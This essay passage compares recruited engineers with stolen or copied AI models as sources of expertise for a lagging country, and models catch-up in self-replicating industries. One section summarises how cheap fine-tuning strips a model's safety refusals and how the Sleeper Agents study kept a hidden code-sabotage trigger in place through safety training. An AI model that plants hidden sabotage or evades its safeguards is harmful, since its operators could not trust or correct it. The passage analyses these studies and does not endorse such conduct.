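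Recruited engineers and copied models both go out of date. A recruit loses touch with his old laboratory on the day he leaves, as the former ASML engineers in Shenzhen have, but he keeps learning from his new work, as Karl-Heinz Bringer did in France. A copied model can keep notes and read a project's files, but its weights don't change until somebody trains it further, which takes chips, data and skilled people. Meanwhile, the original model's owner is training a successor. MiniMax switched to the new Claude model within a day, which suggests that its engineers placed little value on the old model's answers once a better source existed. A customer who pays for access avoids this problem, because the owner replaces the model for all its customers, but gives up control.

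A copied model may also contain little information about how it was made. An engineer from Anthropic could tell a new employer which training methods failed, how the company cleans its data and why it abandoned a promising design. The company's model could provide these details only if they had been in its training data, and a developer has good reason to leave them out. For someone trying to build AI models, stolen weights are therefore more like a captured V-2 than one of its designers. They can be measured, run and modified, but they do not show how to make the next model. For someone building rockets or machine tools, the same weights are closer to an engineer, because the model was trained on the published literature in those fields.

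The same limit applies to any company's unpublished practice. Zeiss's way of polishing mirrors for chipmaking machines is unlikely to be in any model's training data unless Zeiss put it there, but a retired Zeiss optician knows it from doing the work. A latecomer therefore has reason to hire experts as well as copy models, and a firm with valuable secrets has reason to be careful about which models it trains on its own records.

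Recruits can also leave, as several of Meta's did. A stolen or downloaded copy stays for as long as its holder wants it.

### Would a stolen model refuse to work?

A model might withhold its help, as many of the Germans on Gorodomlya island did, if its developer had trained it to. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, tells Claude to withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights. But the constitution also tells Claude not to deceive or sabotage the people who hold it, try to copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown.

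These limits make the refusal a weak defence against theft. Anthropic accepts this because it does not want a model that fights its operators whenever it concludes that they are illegitimate. A model could reach that conclusion by mistake or be tricked into it, and Anthropic's own staff might then be unable to correct it.

Claude would also have to find out that it had been stolen. The Germans woken by Soviet soldiers at four in the morning knew what was happening to them, but a model has only the text and images its operator supplies, and a thief has no reason to mention the theft.

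Retraining would probably remove the refusal in any case. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues undid most of an OpenAI model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. That model was much weaker than current ones, and OpenAI had presumably not tried very hard to make its refusals durable. The result still suggests that refusal is a shallow behaviour, added late in training, that someone else can remove.

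Some trained behaviour does survive retraining. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and code with hidden flaws when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. But it survived partly because the retraining never showed the models the cue that triggered it. A thief can easily see an open refusal, and would then know exactly what to train against. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether retraining would undo this part of Claude's constitution.

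Hidden flaws should worry a latecomer more than refusals. Soviet engineers feared that their German colleagues would sabotage the work, but they could watch them or ask another German for a second opinion. Someone who downloads or steals a model cannot yet read its weights well enough to rule out similar sabotage.

Distillation mostly avoids the problem of refusal because the developer chooses which answers to train on. Anthropic expects that models built this way will not keep its safeguards.

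### How much practical know-how do models hold?

In 1946 British chemical manufacturers complained that much of the know-how in German plants was impossible to put into words. AI models nevertheless contain some knowledge that an investigator at the time could have got only by standing next to the operator, because people have since recorded a great deal that never reached an official report. They describe failed welds in online forums, post photographs of ruined experiments and film themselves adjusting machines, and AI developers train on much of this material.

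AI systems do well on written questions about practical work. Götting and colleagues (2025), in *Virology Capabilities Test*, asked specialists to write questions, often with a picture, about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, and to choose problems that were hard to look up. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22 percent of the questions they were given, which were matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, answered 44 percent correctly.

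AI models have helped much less with hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They all worked on a set of biological tasks in a real laboratory. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5 percent of the group with AI (roughly four people) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the group without it (roughly five people).

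So few people finished that the trial could only have detected a very large effect on that measure. The results for the separate tasks are more informative. The group with AI did better in four of the five, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded against 55 percent. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may not have helped at all.

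*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI answered biology questions on a computer about four times as accurately as novices without it. The difference between this fourfold gain and the 1.4-fold gain at the bench is a measure of how much of the bench work a model could not explain, but only a rough one, because the tasks, the people and some of the models were different. Novices at the bench also have to notice that something is wrong before they can ask about it.

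Neither trial shows how much a current model would help a latecomer's engineers. Both used models that are now well out of date. Trained engineers would also know better which questions to ask and which answers to distrust, but they would have less to learn from a model, so their experience could make the benefit larger or smaller.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a small experiment called Project Fetch. The company divided eight employees who were not robotics experts into two teams, one with access to Claude, and asked each to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its largest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where confusing online instructions delayed the other team for hours. With only two teams, one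 clever member could have produced the difference, and Claude's help was mostly with software.

Epoch AI's furniture test is closer to manual work because the model has to understand how physical parts fit together. But the test does not involve assembling the furniture, and a person who understands a diagram perfectly may still make mistakes during assembly, such as stripping a screw.

A model can acquire practical knowledge that was not in its training if somebody connects it to equipment. In February 2026 OpenAI and the American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had linked GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model proposed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, the laboratory's machines tested them, and the model used the results to propose more. After six rounds and some 36,000 mixtures, the cost of producing the protein was 40 percent lower than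 the best earlier result. People still prepared and loaded the materials. The gain came from a laboratory that could run thousands of small, cheap trials, which a latecomer would not have obtained by copying the model.

North American Aviation's early trouble with rocket engines illustrates the division. Any good current model would warn against using mild steel for a part that holds liquid oxygen, because textbooks describe the danger. For the injector, a model could have suggested hole patterns and helped interpret the results. That might have made many of the test firings unnecessary, but the company would still have needed the test stand.

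Models have gained practical skill fastest in AI research itself, since nearly all the work takes place on computers and produces results as numbers and text. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be too generous or may count easy work as equal to hard work. But the increase is so steep that it would still be large even if the estimate were considerably wrong.

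This partly makes up for what a latecomer in AI cannot learn from a stolen model about how it was made. The latecomer could have the copies work on rediscovering the missing methods, as the Soviet engineers did with their incomplete V-2s, and it would have far more workers than they had. But it would also need many chips for the experiments, and the owner of the original would be doing the same work with a newer model.

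## What acquired expertise would be worth in a self-replicating industry

The Soviet copy of the V-2 entered service about six years after the German original, but the delay did little lasting harm because missiles do not produce more missiles. A delay would matter more in a self-replicating industry, which is a set of machines that can produce most or all of the parts for further sets like itself, so its capacity can double repeatedly. If both countries' industries doubled every year, a country that started six years after its rival would have one sixty-fourth of the rival's capacity.

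Nobody has built a self-replicating industry, so any estimate of what expertise would be worth in one is an inference from paper designs, growth models and the record of older industries.

### The seed factory

A seed factory is the smallest starting set of machines from which a self-replicating industry can grow. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-replication around 1950. He imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts, with instructions stored on a memory tape. The machine picks up parts, checks each one against the tape, and joins the right ones together until it has built a second machine. It then copies its tape into the new machine and switches it on, so the new machine has the instructions to build a third.

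Von Neumann's self-replicating machine built copies of itself from ready-made parts. The best-known design for a factory that starts from raw soil comes from a 1980 NASA summer study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982). The study proposed landing 100 tonnes of machinery on the Moon, including mining robots, a chemical plant to separate the elements in the soil, workshops, assembly robots and a canopy of solar cells. The robots would spend a year setting up the factory on a disc 120 metres across. The factory would then make 100 tonnes of its own components in one working year, enough for a second factory.

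The team's growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. One seed would become 512 factories after ten working years if each factory worked only on its own copy. If all the machines helped to build the next copy instead, new factories would start work sooner and the total would be 12,367.

The difficult part is closure, the factory's ability to make all its own parts. Earlier studies of space factories had reached 90 to 96 percent closure on paper, for plants that did not have to copy themselves. The remaining 4 to 10 percent are "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make. An engineer can add a machine to make a missing part, but that machine has its own parts, some of which may need further machines. The process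 ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part.

The last few percent of a factory's materials also require the most soil. The team calculated that a lunar factory could get more than 90 percent of its materials by processing between 2 and 14 kg of soil for each kilogram of output. To get all of them, the team's design, which uses only 18 elements, would need 45 kg. A factory with the same mix of materials as American industry would need almost 3,000 kg.

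NASA engineers later looked for a way to avoid landing a complete factory. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016; first appeared in 2013) describes an industry that starts with 7.7 tonnes of equipment controlled remotely from Earth. This equipment cannot copy itself, but it builds a cruder second generation that is made of poor alloys and weighs 2.5 times as much. Each later generation improves on the last. The paper compares the process to starting with machines of the 1700s and working forward to the present. Earth supplies the electronics until the fifth generation, which makes its own chips, and the sixth generation needs nothing from Earth.

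In Metzger and colleagues' model, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years would grow into 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. With faster manufacturing and 41 tonnes landed, the totals could reach 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. The model is a simple spreadsheet that excludes the cost of developing the machines and operating them from Earth.

### What exists in 2026

Some machines make some of their own parts. The RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that began as a British university project in 2005, prints many of its own plastic parts, but its owner has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble it. The Japanese company Fanuc uses its robots to help build more robots, but gets chips and many other parts from outside suppliers.

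Robots have become cheaper and more capable. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. He says that the factories and machines needed for a fully automated economy do not exist yet.

Industry on the Moon is still only planned. In August 2026 Elon Musk told investors that his company SpaceX intended to build satellite factories there (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). The company's Starship rocket would deliver robots to do the assembly (Loupia, 2026, *Et maintenant, SpaceX veut construire des usines sur la Lune*). Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*, reports that SpaceX will also compete for $10 billion of NASA contracts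 for a lunar base.

Musk has spoken of a "self-growing city" on the Moon within ten years. *Musk Wants a Self-Growing Moon City in 10 Years* (Rabie, 2026) cites a study which found that a city of over a million people would use up the Moon's estimated 600 million tonnes of water ice in a little over two years. The limit would affect a factory much less than a city, because robots don't need drinking water. But Metzger and colleagues rely on the same ice for plastics and rocket fuel, so they want to move the centre of the industry to the asteroids as soon as possible.

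The time needed to develop a first seed factory is hard to estimate. *Self-replicating systems*, a 1980 NASA memorandum by von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, set out a 20-year programme of development and demonstration. Georg von Tiesenhausen had worked at Peenemünde and joined von Braun's group in Huntsville in 1953, so one of the first engineers to study the subject for NASA was a German recruit. AI could make the work much faster now, but nobody has tested by how much.

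### How fast it might grow

The doubling time of such an industry matters as much as the delay in starting it. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates the doubling time for an entire economy on Earth, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that robots and computers do all the work, so the economy can produce its own workers, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole economy could grow.

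He estimates that the economy would double roughly every year, or in somewhat under two years once he allows for construction delays. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years, and one that reinvested only half its output would take 20 months. The calculation is cautious in assuming no new technology, but it also makes the very large assumption that AI can do all the work humans do. Binder notes in his technical post, *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best.

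The NASA team's factory would take two calendar years per doubling, which is in a similar range. Metzger and colleagues are more optimistic about the later stages and suppose that energy use could triple every year, doubling in under eight months. None of these figures comes from a working system.

### The arithmetic of a late start

Suppose that two countries each start with one seed factory, and that both industries double every T years. The latecomer starts L years after the leader. When the leader's industry is t years old, the leader has 2^(t/T) factories and the latecomer has 2^((t−L)/T). The leader is therefore always 2^(L/T) times as large, and the latecomer's share of the total is

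1 / (1 + 2^(L/T)).

| Catch-up lag (L) | Share if T is 1 year | Share if T is 2 years | Share if T is 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 41% | 47% |
| 3 years | 11% | 26% | 40% |
| 5 years | 3% | 15% | 33% |

The formula no longer contains t, the age of the industry. The gap in tonnes of machinery widens every year, but the latecomer's share stays where it was on the day it started. That share depends on the lag measured in doublings. A five-year lag leaves the leader 32 times as large if capacity doubles every year, but only twice as large if doubling takes five years.

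If hired engineers or a copied AI system save the latecomer two years, they multiply its size relative to the leader by 2^(2/T), where T is the doubling time in years. That is a factor of 4 if T is one year, 2 if T is two years and about 1.3 if T is five. With yearly doubling, saving even one month makes the latecomer 6 percent larger relative to the leader. The US Army left von Braun's group without a major project for five years, and in an industry that doubled every year, the same wait would have divided the latecomer's relative size by 32.

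### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that both sides start with equal seeds, grow at the same constant rate, and never run out of anything. Each assumption could easily be wrong.

A latecomer could start with more than one seed. If T is one year, starting with eight seeds makes up for a three-year lag, because one seed takes three doublings to become eight. For the NASA design, that would mean landing 800 tonnes on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues estimate that each tonne landed requires about four tonnes in low Earth orbit. At their starting launch price of $10,000 per kilogram, getting 3,200 tonnes there would cost $32 billion, though launches have become cheaper since. A rich latecomer might therefore do better to buy more hardware than to recruit the leader's engineers, if it already has a working design.

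Growth rates may also differ. Suppose the leader's industry doubles every T₁ years, and the latecomer's starts L years later but doubles every T₂ years, where T₂ is shorter. The latecomer then catches up L × T₁/(T₁ − T₂) years after the leader began. Of the NASA team's two ways of organising the work, the one in which every machine helps with the next copy cuts the doubling time from one working year to about 0.7. If only the latecomer worked this way, and it started three working years behind, it would catch up slightly under ten working years after the leader began.

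Expertise that shortens the doubling time is therefore worth more in the long run than expertise that only brings forward the start. But the leader has more experience and may well shorten its doubling time first. If the leader doubled every year and the latecomer started three years later and doubled every 15 months, the latecomer would have 4.5 percent of the total ten years after the leader began, compared with 11 percent if both doubled every year.

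*How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview with Binder by the research group Forethought, covers thermodynamic limits on how fast an industry can grow, though Binder does not regard scarce raw materials as a hard barrier. If each country can expand only on its own territory, the leader fills its territory first and stops, then loses its lead when the latecomer fills its own a few years later.

A shared territory gives the opposite result. The NASA team calculated that about 3 billion seed factories would cover the whole Moon. One seed that doubled every year would reach that number in about 32 years. If two countries both grew at that rate until no room was left, a latecomer with a five-year lag would end up with 3 percent of the surface and no obvious way of getting more.

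### Could a head start become permanent?

Metzger and colleagues warn that the first nation to control a robotic industry in space would have a "perpetual lead" over any nation that started later, until the industry reached the limits of the solar system. The formula supports them on the lead but not necessarily on dominance, since a country with a third of the total would still be a serious power.

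Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) also notes that equal exponential growth leaves every country's share of world output unchanged, but suggests that growth might itself speed up after AI can do all human work. More output would pay for more robots and AI, which would increase output faster still. The essay models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), in which a country with a larger starting output Y₀ also grows faster. If one country starts twice as large as another, its output in this equation becomes infinite by the time the smaller country's has doubled. Infinite output is impossible, so the equation has to break down before then, but until it does, a small lead turns into a very large one.

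Forethought considers several objections to this conclusion. Countries that trade grow as a bloc, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the rest of the world if other countries traded among themselves. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output. Forethought considers this possible because America and its allies already have more than half, and a lead in AI might raise America's own share to about 70 percent. Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs, and breaking off trade would be costly. Forethought replies that a country whose economy was about to start doubling every year might accept a bad year or two.

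The objection Forethought finds hardest to answer is that laggards can copy the leader. The leader has to discover everything, while laggards can buy its products and take them apart, hire its people, and train their AI on its AI's answers. Stopping this would take a large and well-coordinated effort, and the leader's own companies would be working against it. In the essay's example, American AI systems instruct workers in German factories, because the machines and workers are there. Much of the new physical industry would then grow outside the United States with American help.

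In the simple formula, acquired expertise saves a latecomer some years. If growth keeps speeding up, that expertise may also determine whether the latecomer can still compete at all.

A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* predicts the opposite. The commenter argues that once AI systems do all the important research, no people will know the secrets, so nobody could leak them or take them to another employer. The commenter also expects that it would be easy to stop AI systems from leaking and that the leader would be well protected against hacking. The point about people is persuasive, but the point about hacking is much less certain, because one stolen file could contain more information than any defector has ever taken.

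A country could make a temporary lead last by occupying resources in space. Forethought expects that a country with 90 percent of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others would then catch up. They could not catch up if the leader had already occupied 90 percent of the solar system's usable resources. Whether a country with a smaller lead could take nearly everything depends on whether being first brings some special advantage in space, and the essay leaves that open.

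The leader in AI also need not lead in industry. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether an authoritarian state might lose the race to general AI and still win the race to industrial dominance. That is possible because, if capacity doubles every year, a country that starts a year late with four times as many factories, machine tools and power stations is ahead from the day it starts.

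### A worked example

Suppose a seed factory takes two years to design and three years to build and debug, and the latecomer begins on the day the leader's factory starts to copy itself. Without help, the latecomer's lag is five years. It can try to shorten the lag in several ways. The durations in the table are assumptions, and only the shares follow from the formula.

| What the latecomer acquires | Design | Build and debug | Lag | Share if T is 1 year | Share if T is 5 years |
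|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 3% | 33% |
| A copied AI system | 6 months | 3 years | 3.5 years | 8% | 38% |
| Engineers from the leader's factory | 1 year | 18 months | 2.5 years | 15% | 41% |
| Both | 6 months | 18 months | 2 years | 20% | 43% |
| A working seed factory | none | 1 year to set up | 1 year | 33% | 47% |

When T is one year, the copied AI system almost triples the latecomer's share by removing most of the design work. But even if the system produced a perfect design overnight, building would still take three years and the share would be 11 percent, unless the system also made building faster. The engineers do better in this table only because the example assumes that they know why the leader's first furnaces cracked and which tests the leader could have skipped.

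Different assumptions could reverse the ranking of the options. If design took ten years and building three, an AI system that removed nine years of design would multiply the latecomer's size by 512 at yearly doubling, far more than any saving in building time could. The 20-year programme of von Tiesenhausen and Darbro suggests that people once expected development to take a long time. If doubling took five years, all the options would lie between 33 and 47 percent, and a government might reasonably decide that none of them was worth a diplomatic crisis.

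### Why a copied AI system might be enough

The best reason to expect a large role for copied AI is that a self-replicating factory that runs without people has to command every process itself, a requirement the NASA team calls information closure. It can't depend on a technician who knows by the sound of a pump that something is wrong, so somebody must already have turned that skill into software and sensors. Anyone with access could then copy the kind of know-how that the Allies could get in 1945 only by working next to a German. This is an inference from the definition of such a factory, but a fairly safe one if the factory is fully automatic.

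The file might not be large. The NASA team estimated that a complete description of its seed factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, less than a twentieth of the size of a large open-weight AI model in 2026. The estimate is very rough and more than forty years old, and the models that control modern robots would make the file larger. Metzger and colleagues likewise write that robots' skills would be "learned once then transmitted electronically" to all the others.

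However, the latecomer would have to copy the right software. A general AI model would probably lack the leader's unpublished methods, while the factory's control software would contain the debugged know-how. A spy who could take only one should probably take the control software, especially if the latecomer already had a decent general model.

Designing for closure also suits AI. The NASA team's procedure checks a design against eleven questions, such as whether the system can assemble all its machines and extract all its materials. Each question has three versions, because the factory must be able to make every item, make enough of it and make it fast enough. Whenever the answer is no, the designers must add or change a machine and ask the questions again. The work ranges from mining to microchip production, and AI models could do much of it on computers.

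AI would save labour after the design stage too. Metzger and colleagues expected that a growing and expensive staff on Earth would have to steer the lunar robots until the robots could operate on their own. A latecomer with capable AI could do without most of these people from the start.

### What copying would not speed up

Many steps would take as long for an expert as for a beginner. Metzger and colleagues found that the speed of 3D printers was critical. Commercial machines at the time printed 0.10 to 0.15 kg per hour, and at that rate one generation of lunar equipment could take as long as ten years to make the next. They suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in metal, which should raise the rate to 1 kg per hour. This shows what expertise can do, but the method is published, so a latecomer would not have to steal it. Sunlight mattered nearly as much. When the researchers reduced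 the share of each lunar month with solar power from 70 to 40 percent, the industry grew to less than a tenth of the size it reached otherwise.

On Earth, Binder expects the build-out to begin slowly because machine tools are scarce and there are hardly any autonomous robots. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. A latecomer with perfect copies of the leader's plans would still need time to build its power stations.

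Testing takes time as well. If heating a furnace, running it and letting it cool takes a week, one furnace allows about fifty trials a year, however many copies of an AI model study the results. A country can build more furnaces and run them side by side, and good simulations can replace some trials. But it will still take about a year to find out which parts wear out after a year of use.

Vitamin parts, such as chips, could be the tightest limit on growth, and a rival could exploit it. If 4 percent of each 100-tonne factory has to be imported, the first copy needs 4 tonnes of imports, and growing from 512 factories to 1,024 takes about 2,000 tonnes. A latecomer that could buy only a fixed amount each year could add only a fixed number of factories each year, so its growth would stop being exponential. A leader that controlled the supply of chips would not need to guard its engineers or software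 very carefully.

A commenter on Binder's post *The AI industrial explosion part 1* had long thought that advanced chip production was plausibly the main bottleneck to doubling physical capital, but on balance does not expect it to prevent fast growth. China's slow progress in lithography makes the worry reasonable. A latecomer might avoid the bottleneck by using older, simpler chips, as Metzger and colleagues propose for the early lunar industry.

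The value of a stolen AI system also depends on what AI the latecomer already has. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, so suppose that a latecomer's own AI could design the seed factory in eight months and a stolen one in six. The theft would save two months, which would make the latecomer's industry 12 percent larger if it doubles every year. That gain is useful but much smaller than the factor of nearly three in the worked example, which compared a copied AI system with no AI at all.

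Such a latecomer might need only proof that a self-replicating factory works. In the Soviet case, Harrison ranked proof of this kind above the German specialists. The idea of such a factory has been public since 1980, but a working one would give the latecomer a reason to pay for its own. It would also show that the problem of closure can be solved, so engineers would not waste years wondering. The leader could hardly hide the factory for long, since an industry that doubles every year soon becomes visible from orbit.

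### When engineers would still be worth hiring

Human engineers would probably be worth most at the start of the industrial explosion. Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs machines that replicate on their own, and finally builds things atom by atom. While people still do the physical work, they will have a good deal of know-how that nobody has written down. A latecomer would then have the same reason to recruit the leader's technicians as China had to recruit former ASML engineers. Most of that reason disappears once the factories can run without people.

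If vitamin parts, which the seed factory can't make for itself, limit how fast the industry grows, a latecomer might find its most valuable recruits among the leader's suppliers of bearings, optics and chips. The factory's designers would have worked with AI and left a record of nearly everything they did, but the suppliers' employees might not have, because their firms would have kept their methods to themselves.

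Suppose a recruited team gets the factory running three months sooner. If the latecomer's industry doubles every year, it will be roughly 19 percent larger than it would have been without them. If it doubles every five years, it will be only about 4 percent larger. For an industry that might eventually exceed the rest of the economy, even 4 percent would pay for very generous salaries. But the recruits would have to arrive early. If the latecomer waits a year for an expert to get a visa or a security clearance, it could lose more time than he saves.

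Good recruits could also shorten the doubling time. They could teach a latecomer's staff or AI systems how to improve each generation of machines, as Soviet instructors did in the Chinese steel plants. Their contribution would then grow with every doubling. But the latecomer's AI would also be learning from the same machines, and might soon know them better than the recruits.

Hiring away the leader's engineers would do little to hold it back if its AI systems and factory software already contain what those engineers know. A rival that wanted to slow the leader would have to deny it chips, launch sites or energy.

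### Buying or capturing a working factory

A captured V-2 showed Soviet engineers what to build, but they still had to create the industry to build it. A captured seed factory would include some of the industry needed to reproduce it. It would provide hardware, documents and proof that the technology works, and its control software would do much of the experts' work. If it could copy itself, the latecomer would not have to understand it before using it. Hardware would then be the best carrier of the technology. This is the assumption behind the last row of the worked example.

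The NASA team foresaw a trade in such factories. The study borrows the physicist Freeman Dyson's idea of an "egg machine", which a developing country could buy for a small down payment and which would grow into a complete set of basic industries within a few years. Because every customer could become a competitor, the team suggested selling a "mule", a factory that lacks some software or process it needs to copy itself. The team expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that restored the missing piece, and doubted that any government or company could stop the factories from spreading for long. A seller would have more control if the factory needed vitamin parts, because a customer can copy software but has to keep buying chips.

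A stolen factory might also suit its new location poorly. Its designers would have matched it to the soil and energy supply of one place, and ore elsewhere could lack an element it needs. It would also be an old model. The leader would keep improving its machines, and a latecomer who could only copy would double more slowly and fall further behind, as in the case of unequal growth rates. But the Chinese steel plants without trained staff took up to 20 years to lose their lead. At yearly doubling, 20 years is enough for one factory to become a million, and the latecomer would probably work out how to improve its factories in that time.

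Capturing a self-replicating factory would become easier as the leader built more of them, but it would also help the thief less. The leader can guard its first factory closely. After ten doublings it has 1,024 to guard, and a thief who takes one is ten doublings behind.

All this assumes that the industry comes in units small enough to steal. The NASA factory, at 100 tonnes, is small enough. Metzger and colleagues avoid the word "self-replicator" because they expect specialised sites that supply each other, with perhaps a single laboratory making chips for the whole Moon. Binder's economy consists of hundreds of industries spread across a continent, which nobody could carry off. A country that seized one site would get a chip factory with no source of silicon, or a steelworks with no robots, and would still need people or AI systems that understood how to build the rest.
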